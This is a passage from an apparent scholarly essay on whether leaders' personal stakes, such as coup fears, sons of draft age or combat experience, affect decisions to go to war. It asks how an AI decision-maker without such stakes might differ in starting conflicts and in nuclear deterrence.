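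Cause and effect can run both ways, because the threat of a coup may lead to war and the threat of war may lead to a coup. Chiozza and Goemans addressed this in *Peace through Insecurity* (2003) with a two-stage method. They first predicted each leader's risk of losing office from other information, then used that prediction instead of the actual outcome to explain who started crises. Leaders at greater risk started fewer crises. This earlier study combined all forms of removal into one risk, which may be why it found only this restraint and missed the opposite effect of the risk of forcible removal. The method also requires something that affects a leader's security without affecting war in any other way, which is hard to find. A recession, for example, endangers a leader but also leaves less money for the army.

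The records are also limited as a comparison with AI because every leader in them had something to lose. Democratic leaders who cannot stand again come closest to having no electoral stake. In *Democratic Peace and Electoral Accountability* (2014), Paola Conconi, Nicolas Sahuguet and Maurizio Zanardi found that democracies were more likely to become involved in conflict when a term limit barred the leader from re-election. This supports the view that having to face voters restrains leaders. But a president in a final term still has other personal stakes, and usually a party that wants to win the next election.

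## Whether leaders start wars to escape trouble at home

A diversionary war is one that a leader starts to improve their own position at home. The idea is at least as old as Shakespeare, whose dying Henry IV advises his son to "busy giddy minds with foreign quarrels", and historians have explained many real wars this way. Levy's *Domestic Politics and War* describes the influence of Fritz Fischer, a German historian who stressed the social and economic pressures behind Germany's aggressive policy before 1914.

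The political scientist Jack Levy reviewed the theory in *The Diversionary Theory of War* (1989). Historians had plenty of examples, but political scientists who compared many countries had found hardly any relationship between unrest at home and conflict abroad. In 1987, Patrick James had complained that "so much common sense in theory" had seldom found so little support in practice.

If leaders often start wars to escape trouble at home, a decision-maker with no position to protect would remove a cause of war. The benefit depends on how often leaders do this and which ones do.

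### How a foreign conflict could help

One proposed mechanism is that an outside enemy unites the public. The sociologist Georg Simmel argued in 1898 that conflict with outsiders binds a group together, and Lewis Coser developed the argument in 1956. People who feel their nation is threatened put aside their quarrels with the government, and the leader can blame foreigners for problems at home. Coser added that the group must already have some cohesion, because a threat can split a badly divided society. Later writers often dropped this condition.

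The other mechanism needs no surge of patriotism. If voters judge leaders by results, as in Downs and Rocke's account, a successful war is conspicuous evidence of competence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that voters give their prime minister an even chance of being competent and will keep the prime minister only if that chance reaches 60 per cent. Competent leaders win 80 per cent of the wars they start, and incompetent ones win 40 per cent. After a victory, the voters' estimate rises to

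(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 67 per cent

and the prime minister survives. After a defeat it falls to 25 per cent, but this prime minister was going to lose the election anyway.

If conflict helps leaders because enemies unite the public, leaders should become more secure in office even when another state attacks or threatens their country. If it helps them because success demonstrates competence, only leaders who do well should benefit.

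### How large rallies are and how long they last

A rally effect is a short rise in a leader's public support during an international crisis. The famous American rallies were large. George H. W. Bush's approval in Gallup's polls rose from about 60 per cent to 89 per cent during the Gulf War in early 1991, but fell below 50 per cent within a year. Most uses of force raise approval much less. Bradley Lian and John Oneal examined 102 American uses of force between 1950 and 1984 and found no average change in the president's approval. After major operations that received prominent news coverage, it rose by only two or three points.

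David Sanders, Hugh Ward and David Marsh estimated in 1987 that the Falklands War added about three percentage points to support for Margaret Thatcher's government for three months. They attributed most of the government's recovery in support to the economy. Other researchers have argued for a larger effect, and Britain's victory is often credited with saving her government.

Some recent rallies have been bigger and lasted longer. The Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, found that Vladimir Putin's approval rose from 71 per cent in February 2022 to 83 per cent in March, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and was still above 80 per cent two years later. Russians may hesitate to criticize Putin to a pollster, and the state controls what they see on television. In Ukraine, the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology found that trust in President Volodymyr Zelensky rose from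 37 per cent in February 2022 to 90 per cent in May, then fell to 64 per cent over the next two years.

An elected leader who wants to exploit a rally in public support therefore has to time the crisis well, and most cannot choose the date of the next election. A war may also produce no lasting rally, as the Republicans' midterm defeats during the war with Iran suggest.

### Leaders at risk start fewer crises

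Polls measure public opinion, but they don't show whether starting a crisis helps a leader stay in office. Chiozza and Goemans tested this in *Peace through Insecurity*, using yearly observations of 1,364 leaders who held power between 1919 and 1992. Their two-stage method estimated both how a leader's insecurity in office affects the chance of starting a crisis and how the likelihood of a crisis affects the chance of losing office.

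Leaders at high risk of losing office were about a third as likely to start a crisis as leaders at low risk. The estimated yearly chance fell from 2.8 to 0.9 per cent for democratic leaders and from 2.4 to 0.8 per cent for autocrats. Diversionary theory predicts the opposite. The estimates also did not support the idea that starting a crisis rallies the public behind a leader, since conditions that made leaders more likely to start one also made them more likely to lose office.

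The results of finished crises look more favourable to the theory. A democratic leader at peace had about a 17 per cent chance of losing office in a given year. The chance was about 9 per cent after a victory or a draw and 15 per cent after a defeat. These figures may overstate what a leader about to fall would gain from starting a crisis, because leaders choose their crises and those who started one may have been unusually likely to win it. Secure leaders can also risk defeat more easily, which fits Kurt Gaubatz's earlier finding that democracies were more likely to enter wars early in the electoral cycle.

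The estimate depends on contestable assumptions, including that a leader's age affects the risk of losing office but has no direct effect on starting crises. But Michael Horowitz, Rose McDermott and Allan Stam later found that older leaders were generally more likely to start military disputes. When Chiozza and Goemans changed a different assumption, about the outcomes of earlier conflicts, the estimated restraining effect of insecurity halved (from −0.330 to −0.165) but remained statistically significant. The size of the effect is uncertain, but neither version shows insecure leaders starting more crises.

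### Why rivals might keep away

Diversion could also be rare because other governments anticipate it. In the earlier bargaining example, each country lost 10 on average from a war, so an unbiased leader would concede up to 10 to avoid one. If a rally would be worth 6 to the leader personally, the leader's net loss from fighting is only 4, so a rival can extract at most 4 by threatening war. If the rally were worth 25, the leader would need a concession of 15 to stay at peace. An unbiased rival would concede at most 10, so threatening this leader would lead to war. Political scientists use the term strategic avoidance for rivals' tendency to keep away from leaders who have a motive to fight.

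Chiozza and Goemans (2004), in *Avoiding Diversionary Targets*, studied 9,306 yearly observations of leaders from 1919 to 1999. They found that leaders at high risk of losing office were about 90 per cent less likely to become targets than leaders at low risk. The pattern was clear among democracies as a group, but Chiozza and Goemans could not distinguish it from chance among autocrats alone or among democratic presidents alone.

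Strategic avoidance makes sense only if targets would gain from a fight. Chiozza and Goemans found that a higher risk of attack had no detectable effect on a leader's chance of losing office (estimate 0.089, standard error 0.188). They acknowledge that yearly data may miss a rally that lasts only a few months, though a rally that brief would not save many leaders. They suggest instead that rivals may take an insecure leader's threats more seriously, because few people would bluff when their jobs are already at risk.

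Whatever the reason for this pattern, a government that replaced an insecure leader with a decision-maker that had no domestic worries might find rivals more willing to challenge it, if the leader's insecurity had been keeping them away.

### Leaders who fear a coup

Goemans (2008) argues in *Which Way Out?* that tests of diversionary theory have given mixed results because they combine regular and forcible removal of leaders. A foreign conflict can greatly reduce a leader's risk of being removed by soldiers but has little effect on the risk of being voted out.

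Idi Amin invaded Tanzania in 1978, when his rule was under threat at home. Uganda's economy was collapsing and he had begun to purge his associates. After his vice-president, General Mustafa Adrisi, was hurt in a suspicious car crash, two regiments that supported Adrisi revolted. Surviving mutineers fled into Tanzania, and Amin sent troops after them. When the Tanzanians recaptured the border area, they found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers where no Tanzanian troops had been. They concluded that Amin's men had executed mutineers and tried to pass them off as battle deaths. Amin needed the invasion to get rid of armed opponents, whether or not it made Ugandans more patriotic.

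Goemans analysed 2,130 leaders between 1919 and 2003. He estimated that starting a conflict cut the risk of forcible removal by about 65 per cent, before counting the effect of the conflict's outcome, and the risk of regular removal by about 38 per cent. The second estimate was much less certain, and conflict had little effect on regular removal when he analysed democracies, mixed regimes and autocracies separately. Being the target of a conflict did not reduce either risk.

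This table gives his estimates for a leader who seized power by force in a mixed regime (partly democratic and partly authoritarian), assuming that any conflict starts and ends in the leader's first year.

| What the leader does | Forcible removal within 1 year | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at peace | 15% | 33% |
| Starts a crisis and wins | 3% | 19% |
| Starts a crisis and draws | 3% | 21% |
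| Starts a crisis and loses | 13% | 37% |
| Starts a war and wins | 2% | 17% |
| Starts a war and draws | 2% | 16% |
| Starts a war and loses | 37% | 62% |

A limited crisis looks like a good bet for this leader, since even losing one hardly changes the risk. War is more dangerous. If victory and a draw are equally useful, war lowers the leader's risk in the first year only when

2(1 − d) + 37d < 15

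where d is the chance of defeat. That holds when d is below about 37 per cent, and the five-year figures give almost the same answer. Defeat makes the leader much less safe than peace would, so Goemans rejects the assumption, which Downs and Rocke make, that a doomed leader has nothing more to lose.

The benefits of winning or drawing a war are statistically uncertain in his model. Leaders who started conflicts may also have already had more loyal armies, in which case the conflicts did not make them safer. In later work, he and Chiozza found that leaders at high risk of forcible removal started more conflicts, which is stronger evidence about motives.

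### Argentina in 1982

Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands (Malvinas) is the standard example of a diversionary war. The military government was unpopular, prices were more than doubling every year, and on 30 March 1982 protesters filled the centre of Buenos Aires. Troops landed on the islands three days later, and cheering crowds replaced the protesters. Goemans lists the invasion among the wars that leaders started in order to prevent a coup.

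In *The Limits of Diversion*, Fravel (2010) tested diversionary theory on two cases it should explain easily, the Falklands invasion and Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in 1974. Researchers call this a most-likely test, because a theory that struggles with its easiest cases is doubtful elsewhere. He found surprisingly little evidence of diversion in either case.

Testimony that Argentina declassified in 2012 strengthens his conclusion on the Falklands. A commission under General Benjamín Rattenbach had questioned the junta and its planners after the war, in secret and under oath. *Was the Malvinas/Falklands a Diversionary War?* (Schenoni, Braniff and Battaglino, 2019) uses this testimony to date the decision to invade. The navy's planners placed it in late December 1981, soon after Leopoldo Galtieri became president, and the junta formally adopted it on 5 January. The junta planned to land on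 15 May, but chose an earlier date because of a confrontation with Britain over South Georgia, another disputed island. The demonstration on 30 March therefore cannot explain the decision.

The junta also did not prepare to exploit a rally in public support. The economy minister learned of the landing on the morning it happened, and the head of intelligence, who could have organized a propaganda campaign, learned only that night. The military had also been aggressive when it was popular. In December 1978, months after Argentina won the football World Cup, it sent a fleet to seize islands that Argentina disputed with Chile, but called off the attack because of a storm and the Pope's offer to mediate.

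The case against diversion has weak points. The witnesses had just lost a war and had an obvious reason to deny that they had sent conscripts to die for their own careers. The planning documents from January are better evidence, but the regime was already in trouble when they were written. Argentina was in a deep recession in 1981, and the main political parties united that July to demand elections. Upp (2011) also interprets the dispute with Chile differently in *Risky Invasions*, arguing that the junta held back in 1978 because it was secure and invaded the Falklands in 1982 because it no longer was.

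Galtieri may also have had a personal motive. Schenoni and colleagues cite recent historical work according to which he accepted the navy's invasion plan in return for its support for his presidency. If so, he agreed to the war to obtain office, whatever the public thought of him. This is closer to Goemans's account, in which rulers worry about officers, than to the idea that rulers start wars to distract the public. A president who did not need the navy's backing would have had less reason to agree.

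Schenoni and colleagues prefer an explanation from prospect theory, which holds that people take bigger risks to recover a loss than to make an equal gain. Argentina had been falling behind its neighbours for decades, and its officers saw the islands as stolen territory. They did not expect to win a war with Britain. Admiral Jorge Anaya, the navy's member of the junta, told the commission that "we could never win". Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen argued in 2001 that the decision came largely from clear-headed calculation, but Anaya's testimony is hard to reconcile with a calculation that Argentina could hold the islands by force.

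A better-informed adviser would probably not have stopped the invasion. At least six intelligence reports between 1979 and 1981 had warned of a sizeable British military response. The junta kept its civilian ministries out of the decision, and its members had committed themselves before most officials knew an invasion was being considered. A machine that made the decision itself would have had no presidency to bargain for, but it might have taken the same risk if it had been instructed to treat the islands as a loss that Argentina had to recover.

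### What removing the motive would achieve

Removing domestic motives might prevent few crises overall, as a rough calculation shows. Chiozza and Goemans put the average leader's chance of starting a crisis at about 1 per cent a year. Suppose, using invented figures, that leaders who fear a coup account for 100 of every 1,000 leader-years and that this fear doubles their chance to 2 per cent. They would then start two crises and the other leaders nine, or 11 in total. Replacing all these leaders with decision-makers who had no domestic motive would prevent one crisis. That would halve the number started by the endangered group but reduce the total by only about 9 per cent.

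Even this small gain assumes that the other 900 leader-years stay as peaceful as before. If the prospect of facing voters restrains those leaders, as *Peace through Insecurity* suggests, removing it would make them more likely to start crises. An increase in their rate from 1 to 1.11 per cent a year would cancel the gain.

Removing the motive could help a government only where leaders fear a coup. But those leaders would have to accept a decider that ignored their survival just when a foreign crisis might be their best chance of keeping power. Galtieri would have had to refuse the navy's terms, and perhaps turn down the presidency as a result.

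## Whether bearing the costs makes decision makers more cautious

Records of leaders cannot show how the same leader would have acted under a different risk. A ruler who fears the army differs in many other ways from one who fears only the voters, and statistics can adjust only for the differences researchers have measured. The American draft came closer to an experiment. It endangered some people or their children and spared others because of things like a birthday or a child's sex, which had nothing to do with their opinions about war.

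### Legislators with sons of draft age

In April 1917, while Congress was debating the draft for the First World War, Hubert Stephens of Mississippi proposed making members of Congress subject to it. Frank Clark of Florida agreed that it would be shameful to send boys to fight "while our precious hides are exempt". The House rejected the proposal by 130 to 86. Some members still had much at risk because their sons could be drafted.

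McGuirk, Hilger and Miller (2017), in *No Kin In The Game*, compared legislators who had draft-age sons with colleagues who had daughters of the same age. They collected 248 votes on conscription between 1917 and 1974, classified 140 of them as clearly for or against the draft, and traced the families of 2,287 legislators. Their main comparison uses 103 of the votes and the 1,427 legislators who had a child of draft age or a few years younger.

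Legislators with a draft-age son voted for conscription 56 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for those with only a daughter that age. Having a son reduced support by 7 to 11 percentage points, depending on what else the researchers adjusted for, while belonging to the president's party was associated with about 11 points more support. The true effect of a son may be larger, since some of the daughters probably had husbands whom the army could draft. Yet McGuirk and colleagues estimate that a man who registered for the draft in these wars had only about a 0.2 per cent chance of dying in battle.

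Among legislators with one son, support for conscription was about 19 points higher if the son was just above the upper age limit for the draft than if he was just below it. There was no similar difference when an only daughter passed the same age. McGuirk and colleagues also followed individual legislators over time and found that support rose by about 12.5 points within a year or so of the youngest son passing the limit.

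McGuirk and colleagues interpret this as self-interest. If a son's exposure had taught legislators how much the draft cost families, they should have gone on opposing it for the sake of other people's sons, but on average they did not. The researchers also estimate that if every legislator had been exposed, 30 of the 88 votes that conscription's supporters won would have gone the other way. The 30 include a 1970 attempt in the Senate to end the draft and a 1971 attempt to withdraw from Southeast Asia.

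A legislator could, however, oppose the draft and still favour a war, preferring that volunteers or other people's sons fight it. On votes unrelated to the draft, legislators with draft-age sons sided with well-known hawks as often as other legislators did. This is weak evidence about their views on war, because those votes cover all of Congress's other business, but it gives no sign that having a son at risk made them more dovish in general.

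Legislators with draft-age sons were not necessarily wiser, either. During the First World War, when conscription was popular, they were less likely to win re-election, but by the Cold War the difference had disappeared. McGuirk and colleagues leave open which group served its voters better. The same question applies to the secure leader in the earlier calculation.

### The draft lottery

On 1 December 1969, US officials drew birthdays at random to decide the order in which young men would be drafted. Each birthday's place in the draw became its lottery number. Men with low numbers were likely to be drafted, and the highest number called was 195 out of 366. An existing research project had interviewed a national sample of high-school seniors in 1965 and did so again in 1973, so it recorded their politics before and after the lottery.

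Erikson and Stoker's *Caught in the Draft* (2011) used these interviews to compare men with low and high draft numbers. Men with low numbers became more opposed to the war, more liberal and more likely to vote Democratic. Military service does not explain the difference, so the prospect of being sent to Vietnam seems to have been enough. A man's draft number had a larger effect on his attitudes than the party he had supported as a teenager.

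The sample included only 260 men, and the effect appeared only among those who had been heading for college. Green and Hyman-Metzger (2024), in the supplement to *The Vietnam Draft Lottery and Whites' Racial Attitudes*, give a likely reason for this difference. Men of this age had been subject to the older draft for years, and by 1969 most had served or received a deferment. Students' deferments ended when they left college, so the lottery changed their prospects more than those of men who had gone straight to work.

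Most of these men were out of danger by the 1973 interviews, but their opposition to the war had lasted, unlike the legislators' opposition to the draft. In 1982 and 1997, those with low draft numbers still thought worse of the Vietnam War. But their more general dovishness had faded, which suggests that they had formed a lasting opinion of that war rather than a lasting caution about war in general. A young man who spends months expecting to be sent to Vietnam may also read and argue about the war far more than a legislator with a son in college.

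Other lottery studies are less consistent. Green and Hyman-Metzger list two studies of students. Among 493 students in Illinois, those at risk were more in favor of rapid withdrawal, but at Northwestern University risk had no effect on willingness to sign an antiwar petition. Henderson studied 571 men and found signs that high risk made them more conservative. Green, Davenport and Hanson surveyed 675 men in 2014 and 2016 and found no lasting effect on their party or political attitudes. The 1969 drawing was also not perfectly random (Berinsky and Chatfield, *An Empirical Justification for the Use of Draft Lottery Numbers*, 2017). Men born late in the year were more likely to get low numbers, though this seems to matter little for research on opinions.

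### Conscription and support for war

Survey experiments can test the same idea on people who face no draft. In *Drafting Support for War*, Horowitz and Levendusky (2011) varied whether Americans read about a war fought by conscripts or by volunteers. Conscription reduced support for the war in several settings. Horowitz and Levendusky attribute the drop to self-interest.

Kriner and Shen (2016), in *Conscription, Inequality, and Partisan Support for War*, complicate that explanation. In their experiment, bringing back the draft reduced Democrats' support for defending South Korea but not Republicans'. Democrats' support fell less when they learned that a draft would spread the sacrifice more equally between rich and poor. A fairer draft is no safer for the respondent, so some of these Democrats were thinking about justice as well as about themselves.

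If conscription makes the public warier, countries with a draft should start fewer conflicts. Margulies reports in *Drafting restraint* that earlier research found little evidence that they do. He suspects those studies went wrong by treating all conscription alike, even though a state that drafts a few thousand men a year puts far fewer families at risk than one that drafts a whole generation.

Governments can also choose which citizens to expose to the risks of war. Atkinson and colleagues found that before the draft lottery, when local draft boards had more discretion, Vietnam deaths were 32 per cent higher in counties with uncompetitive elections than in closely fought ones. The lottery stopped the government from protecting the voters it most needed. Casualties then fell sharply as the United States changed its strategy, and the gap between counties closed. President Richard Nixon had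 begun withdrawing troops months before the lottery, so the lottery may have contributed little to the overall fall, but withdrawal alone would not obviously have closed the gap.

This restraint differs from the one McGuirk and colleagues measured. The lottery did not put Nixon in any more physical danger. If it influenced him, it did so because the people who bore the burden of the war could vote him out, which is close to what Kant had in mind. The president would still face that pressure if an adviser had no personal stake.

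### When war costs fewer soldiers

Drones reverse the experiment by removing a cost. Critics argue that they create a moral hazard, because a country whose pilots sit thousands of miles away can start wars without risking its own people. In the earlier calculation, drones reduce C, the country's cost of fighting, rather than K, the leader's punishment. Halving C from 1 to 0.5 would lower the threshold for war from 55 to 52.5 per cent for the decider with no personal stake and from about 61 to 59 per cent for the secure leader, so both would be more willing to fight.

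Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about a planned attack on al Qaeda bases in Yemen, to be carried out by drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops. Large numbers supported the attack in every version. The odds of giving the strongest support were 28 per cent lower for ground troops than for drones, while drones and crewed aircraft received equal support. Respondents expected more American casualties from a ground attack but did not expect it to be less successful, which suggests that the danger to soldiers lowered support.

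Even this modest estimate may overstate the effect. People who read that a government has chosen drones may guess at the reason, such as that the target is too dangerous for troops, and respond to that guess. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, ran three experiments in which the weather determined whether drones or troops would attack, and support no longer differed between the two.

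Walsh and Schulzke also tested for the moral hazard directly. Respondents read that American forces would use drones, aircraft or ground troops to help Iraqi troops defend a bridge, and that alternatives such as flying in more Iraqi soldiers were either likely or unlikely to work. People were between 10 and 20 per cent less likely to support the attack when an alternative was likely to work, and the reduction was similar for all three kinds of force. If drones made people careless, those who read about a drone strike should have paid little attention to the alternatives.

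These respondents had nothing to lose whichever weapon the government used, but they still cared whether the attack was necessary. In an earlier experiment by Walsh, summarized in Lawfare, the prospect of civilian deaths seemed to reduce support more than the prospect of about 25 American military casualties. People in no danger can evidently care about strangers, at least when they are told explicitly in a survey that strangers will die.

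The experiments provide less evidence about leaders, who are most likely to be tempted to use force. In June 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that the 60-day legal limit on unauthorized hostilities did not apply to its air campaign in Libya, partly because American forces faced no serious threat of casualties. The low risk made it easier to keep fighting without a vote in Congress, whatever the public thought. In 2019 the absence of a pilot had the opposite effect. After Iran shot down an unmanned American surveillance aircraft, Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of a drone.

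Zwald and colleagues found that the public blames operators less for a drone's mistakes when the drone is more autonomous. Weapons that choose their own targets could therefore also make operators less careful, even if the public is no more supportive of war.

### Leaders who have seen combat

If being close to war teaches caution, leaders who have been soldiers should start fewer wars. Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis studied the backgrounds of more than 2,400 leaders between 1875 and 2004 for *Why Leaders Fight* (2015). Leaders who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat were among the most likely to start conflicts, along with former rebels. Leaders who had seen combat were less likely to start conflicts than those who had served without it.

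One explanation is that military training gives people confidence in force, and that some of them then learn its limits in combat. Galtieri fits this explanation, since he was a career officer whose country had not fought a foreign war since 1870. Hitler doesn't fit it, because he spent most of the First World War on the Western Front, where he was wounded, and later started the Second World War.

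These leaders did not enter combat at random, and those who volunteered for the front may have been bolder to begin with. The soldiers whom combat made most cautious may also have avoided politics, and many others died. Christopher Gelpi and Peter Feaver found that between 1816 and 1992, the United States started fewer military disputes when more of its political elite were veterans, but used more force in the disputes it did start. Many of those veterans had never fought, so the result is hard to reconcile with the findings of Horowitz, Stam and Ellis unless American veterans are unusual.

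A president in his sixties will not be sent back to the front, so if his memories of combat restrain him, they do so without any present danger to him. The legislators' restraint, by contrast, ended soon after the danger to their sons did. Nobody has established why officers who have studied war but never seen it start more conflicts. The cause could be inexperience, but it could also be ambition or the habits of military life. An AI system trained on military doctrine need not share that ambition or those habits, so it may not be as prone to start conflicts as these officers are.

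### Self-interest or a more vivid sense of harm

Of the people in these studies, the legislators with daughters come closest to decision makers without a personal stake. They opposed conscription in 37 per cent of votes, compared with 44 per cent for those with sons, so most of the opposition did not depend on having a son at risk. But they still had voters, parties, consciences and perhaps nephews to consider. An AI system has none of these unless its designers supply a substitute. The estimate of 7 to 11 points measures the effect of removing one stake from a person who has many, so it should not be used as an estimate of the difference between a human and a machine that never had any.

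How much of the finding applies to machines depends on why having a son at risk made legislators more cautious. They may only have wanted to protect their sons, a motive that a system with no family cannot have. Or the risk to a son may have made the danger to every young man easier to imagine, so that other people's deaths counted for more. In that case, designers might be able to obtain the same caution by giving those deaths more weight.

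Legislators' support rose after their sons passed draft age, which counts against the idea that they had learned something lasting. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a vivid sense of war's costs can also fade. A father worried about his son's draft notice may feel for other fathers while his son is at risk, and stop thinking about them once his son is safe.

Better evidence would come from cases in which only one of the two motives could affect the vote. Suppose Congress voted on whether to draft men in their forties, and some legislators had 22-year-old sons whom the army could already draft. A father who cared only about his own son might support the change, since a larger pool would make the army less likely to pick his son. A father concerned about the danger to everyone would be more likely to oppose it. McGuirk and colleagues had data on 37 votes on changing the age limits, but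 they left these fathers out of the analysis because some of the changes also lengthened the time a son was at risk.

Legislators whose sons the army had rejected on medical grounds would provide another test. They had nothing to fear from the draft, but had friends and neighbours whose sons did. If they voted like the fathers of daughters, self-interest would be the better explanation. Bereaved legislators would be even more revealing. John Murdock of Arizona, for example, was in Congress when his son was killed in action in 1943. If a legislator who had lost an only son still opposed the draft, fear for that son could not be the reason. There were probably too few such legislators for a statistical test.

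An experiment could test the two motives separately. Some officers playing a war game would lose part of their own pay if they started a war that went badly, and half of all the officers, chosen at random, would first spend an hour with a badly wounded veteran. If the meeting made officers more cautious even when they had no pay at risk, that would support Fisher's belief that leaders need to see the harm rather than share it. If only the money mattered, that would support McGuirk and colleagues' interpretation. A finding that the money made no difference would prove little, though, because losing a week's pay is much less serious than losing a son.

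## Whether a decider without fear can be deterred, and whether its threats are believed

A decision maker's personal stake also matters to the country's enemies, who use threats to frighten the decision maker and must judge how seriously to take the threats they receive in return. A government that gave the decision to a system without fear might become harder to deter, or its own threats might become more convincing. Either effect would depend on what the system counted as a loss and whether anyone could stop it from acting.

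### What a system without fear can respond to

An AI system without fear can still respond to a threat if its designers included the threatened loss in its objective.

In the earlier model, a decider with no personal stake started a war worth +1 to its country. Suppose the opponent now threatens to destroy a port in reply. Let R be the value of the port, s the chance that the opponent would carry out the threat, and w the weight the system gives to losses of this kind. The system's estimate of the war's value becomes

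1 − wsR

With R = 4 and s = 0.5, a system that counts the port at full value (w = 1) calculates −1 and stays at peace. If its designers counted civilian property at a fifth of its value (w = 0.2), it calculates +0.6 and attacks. If they left civilian property out (w = 0), no threat to a port would change its decision.

An opponent cannot see these weights, so it might threaten something the system does not value. The threat must also reach the system. A private warning to an ambassador has no effect on software that works from radar tracks and troop movements unless somebody enters it.

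Theories of nuclear deterrence usually take the decision maker's caution for granted. Kenneth Waltz, an influential American theorist, argued that nuclear weapons make leaders careful because they can easily calculate what an enemy could do to them, and fear it. In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2026) argues that AI undermines this caution because it speeds up decisions, hides the reasoning behind them and introduces biases. A computer can do Waltz's calculation, but she stresses the danger that a system working exactly as designed may misread what the other side is doing, and so calculate from the wrong facts. Governments also keep many nuclear near-misses secret, which leaves gaps in the records a model might use to learn what restrained leaders in the past.

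Zatsepina adds that governments mean different things by deterrence. The Russian term, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back", and it covers active steps to stop an adversary early. A system built on Western ideas might classify such a step as the start of an attack. Her argument is conceptual, and she does not claim to know how Russia uses AI in nuclear decisions. It also mostly concerns humans who take advice from AI, and they still have lives to lose. Misreading the enemy could make them fear an attack when the other side meant only to restrain them.

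### Threats against the leaders themselves

Threats against the ruler personally are the most likely to fail against an AI decider. American nuclear policy moved towards such threats during the Cold War. In the 1960s Defense Secretary Robert McNamara relied on "assured destruction", which the National Institute for Public Policy (2023) describes as a threat to destroy 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. By 1974 official guidance also included political and military leadership targets, according to the National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012).

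President Jimmy Carter (1980) wrote in *Presidential Directive/NSC-59*, signed on 25 July 1980, that any adversary should recognize that "no plausible outcome would represent a victory". A draft that two White House aides, Odom and Welch (1980), submitted that May in *Nuclear Employment PD* shows how planners meant to achieve this. The United States would be able to direct most of its initial response at "military and control targets", and would also have plans for attacking the Soviet "political control system", either at once or after a long delay.

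The draft names systems of control and does not mention killing Soviet leaders, but many leaders would have been in the command centres that American missiles hit. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Carter War Plan Released* (2012) sums up the policy as a threat to the Soviet Union's ability to wage nuclear war and maintain its power. Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defense secretary, later made the threat to the leaders explicit when he said that deterrence should rest on threatening what the Soviet leadership valued most, "namely, itself, its military power and political control".

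Carter's advisers disagreed about what Soviet leaders feared most. At a meeting in April 1979, National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski and Secretary of State Cyrus Vance agreed that the threat to the Soviet population was what "really" deterred Moscow, but Defense Secretary Harold Brown disagreed. Even after decades of American study of the Soviet leadership, the directive's drafters believed that Soviet leaders thought they could win a nuclear war. Studies since the Cold War suggest that this was a misjudgment, as the National Security Archive notes.

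An AI decider might respond to some of Weinberger's threats. The leaders' deaths would affect its decision only if its designers had told it to prevent them. The loss of military power would affect it because a system with fewer missiles is less able to do what its designers built it to do. The loss of political control would matter if its task included keeping the Communist Party in power. McNamara's older threat against cities would work if the designers had given weight to the lives of Soviet citizens. An opponent that could no longer frighten the rulers might therefore go back to threatening cities, which Weinberger said the United States consciously avoided targeting.

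Critics at the time pointed out that targeting leaders also had risks. Jeremy Stone, director of the Federation of American Scientists, asked who would be left to "turn off the war" after an attack on Soviet command centres. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's leading adviser on Soviet affairs, thought that such targeting would make Soviet leaders feel more vulnerable and make the nuclear balance less stable. Leaders who expect to die in the first hour of a war have a reason to arrange for a person or a machine to retaliate after their deaths.

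### Perimeter and its officers

The Soviet system Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, was an arrangement of this kind. Its designers began work in the 1970s, before Carter's directive. Once officials had activated it, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and communications with the leadership had failed, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to officers in a bunker.

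*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) refers to a lower-level official in the bunker, while *Strangelove redux* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) describes three officers. Those in the bunker were to launch small command rockets that would fly across the country and trigger the launch of all the remaining missiles. Nobody knows whether they would have done it. By then retaliation could not have saved anyone they had lost, and a threat against leaders who were already dead could not have restrained them.

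Perimeter was of little use as a public threat because Soviet leaders kept it secret, and it became widely known in the West only in the 1990s. It may have been more useful for reassuring the leaders themselves. If they trusted it, they could wait when a warning was ambiguous, knowing that retaliation was possible even if they died. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, notes that Russia has reportedly kept the system.

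In 2022 North Korea declared that if an attack endangered the command of its nuclear forces, a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately". The Modern War Institute sees this as a possible sign of interest in full automation, though the words could also describe standing orders to officers. Either way, North Korea was warning its enemies that killing Kim Jong Un might not prevent a nuclear strike.

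In 2019, the American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States build its own dead hand. Most governments have taken the opposite position. Erskine and Miller accept that automated launch could in principle strengthen deterrence by making retaliation more likely, but they find very little interest in it anywhere. In 2024, 61 states supported a non-binding text calling for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, Russia has made no such public commitment, although Zatsepina reports that Russian military and political circles broadly agree that humans should keep control.

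### Schelling's problem of commitment

Most people can believe that a country would retaliate after a nuclear attack. A threat to use nuclear weapons first, over something less than survival, is harder to believe because carrying it out against a nuclear-armed enemy would be ruinous. The economist Thomas Schelling made this problem central to nuclear strategy in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966).

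Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government threatens a nuclear strike if a rival seizes an island worth 10 to each of them. Each side would lose 100 in a nuclear exchange. Once the rival has taken the island, the government can accept the loss of 10, or it can strike and lose 110. It is better off accepting, and the rival can work this out beforehand, so it takes the island.

Schelling pointed out that a threat can work without being certain. The rival gains 10 from the island and loses 100 in an exchange, so a risk of more than 10 per cent is enough to deter it. A government can create that risk by letting a crisis become dangerous, for instance by putting its forces on high alert, so that war might start without anyone choosing it. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". A more drastic method is to give up the choice altogether, like a driver in a game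 of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car.

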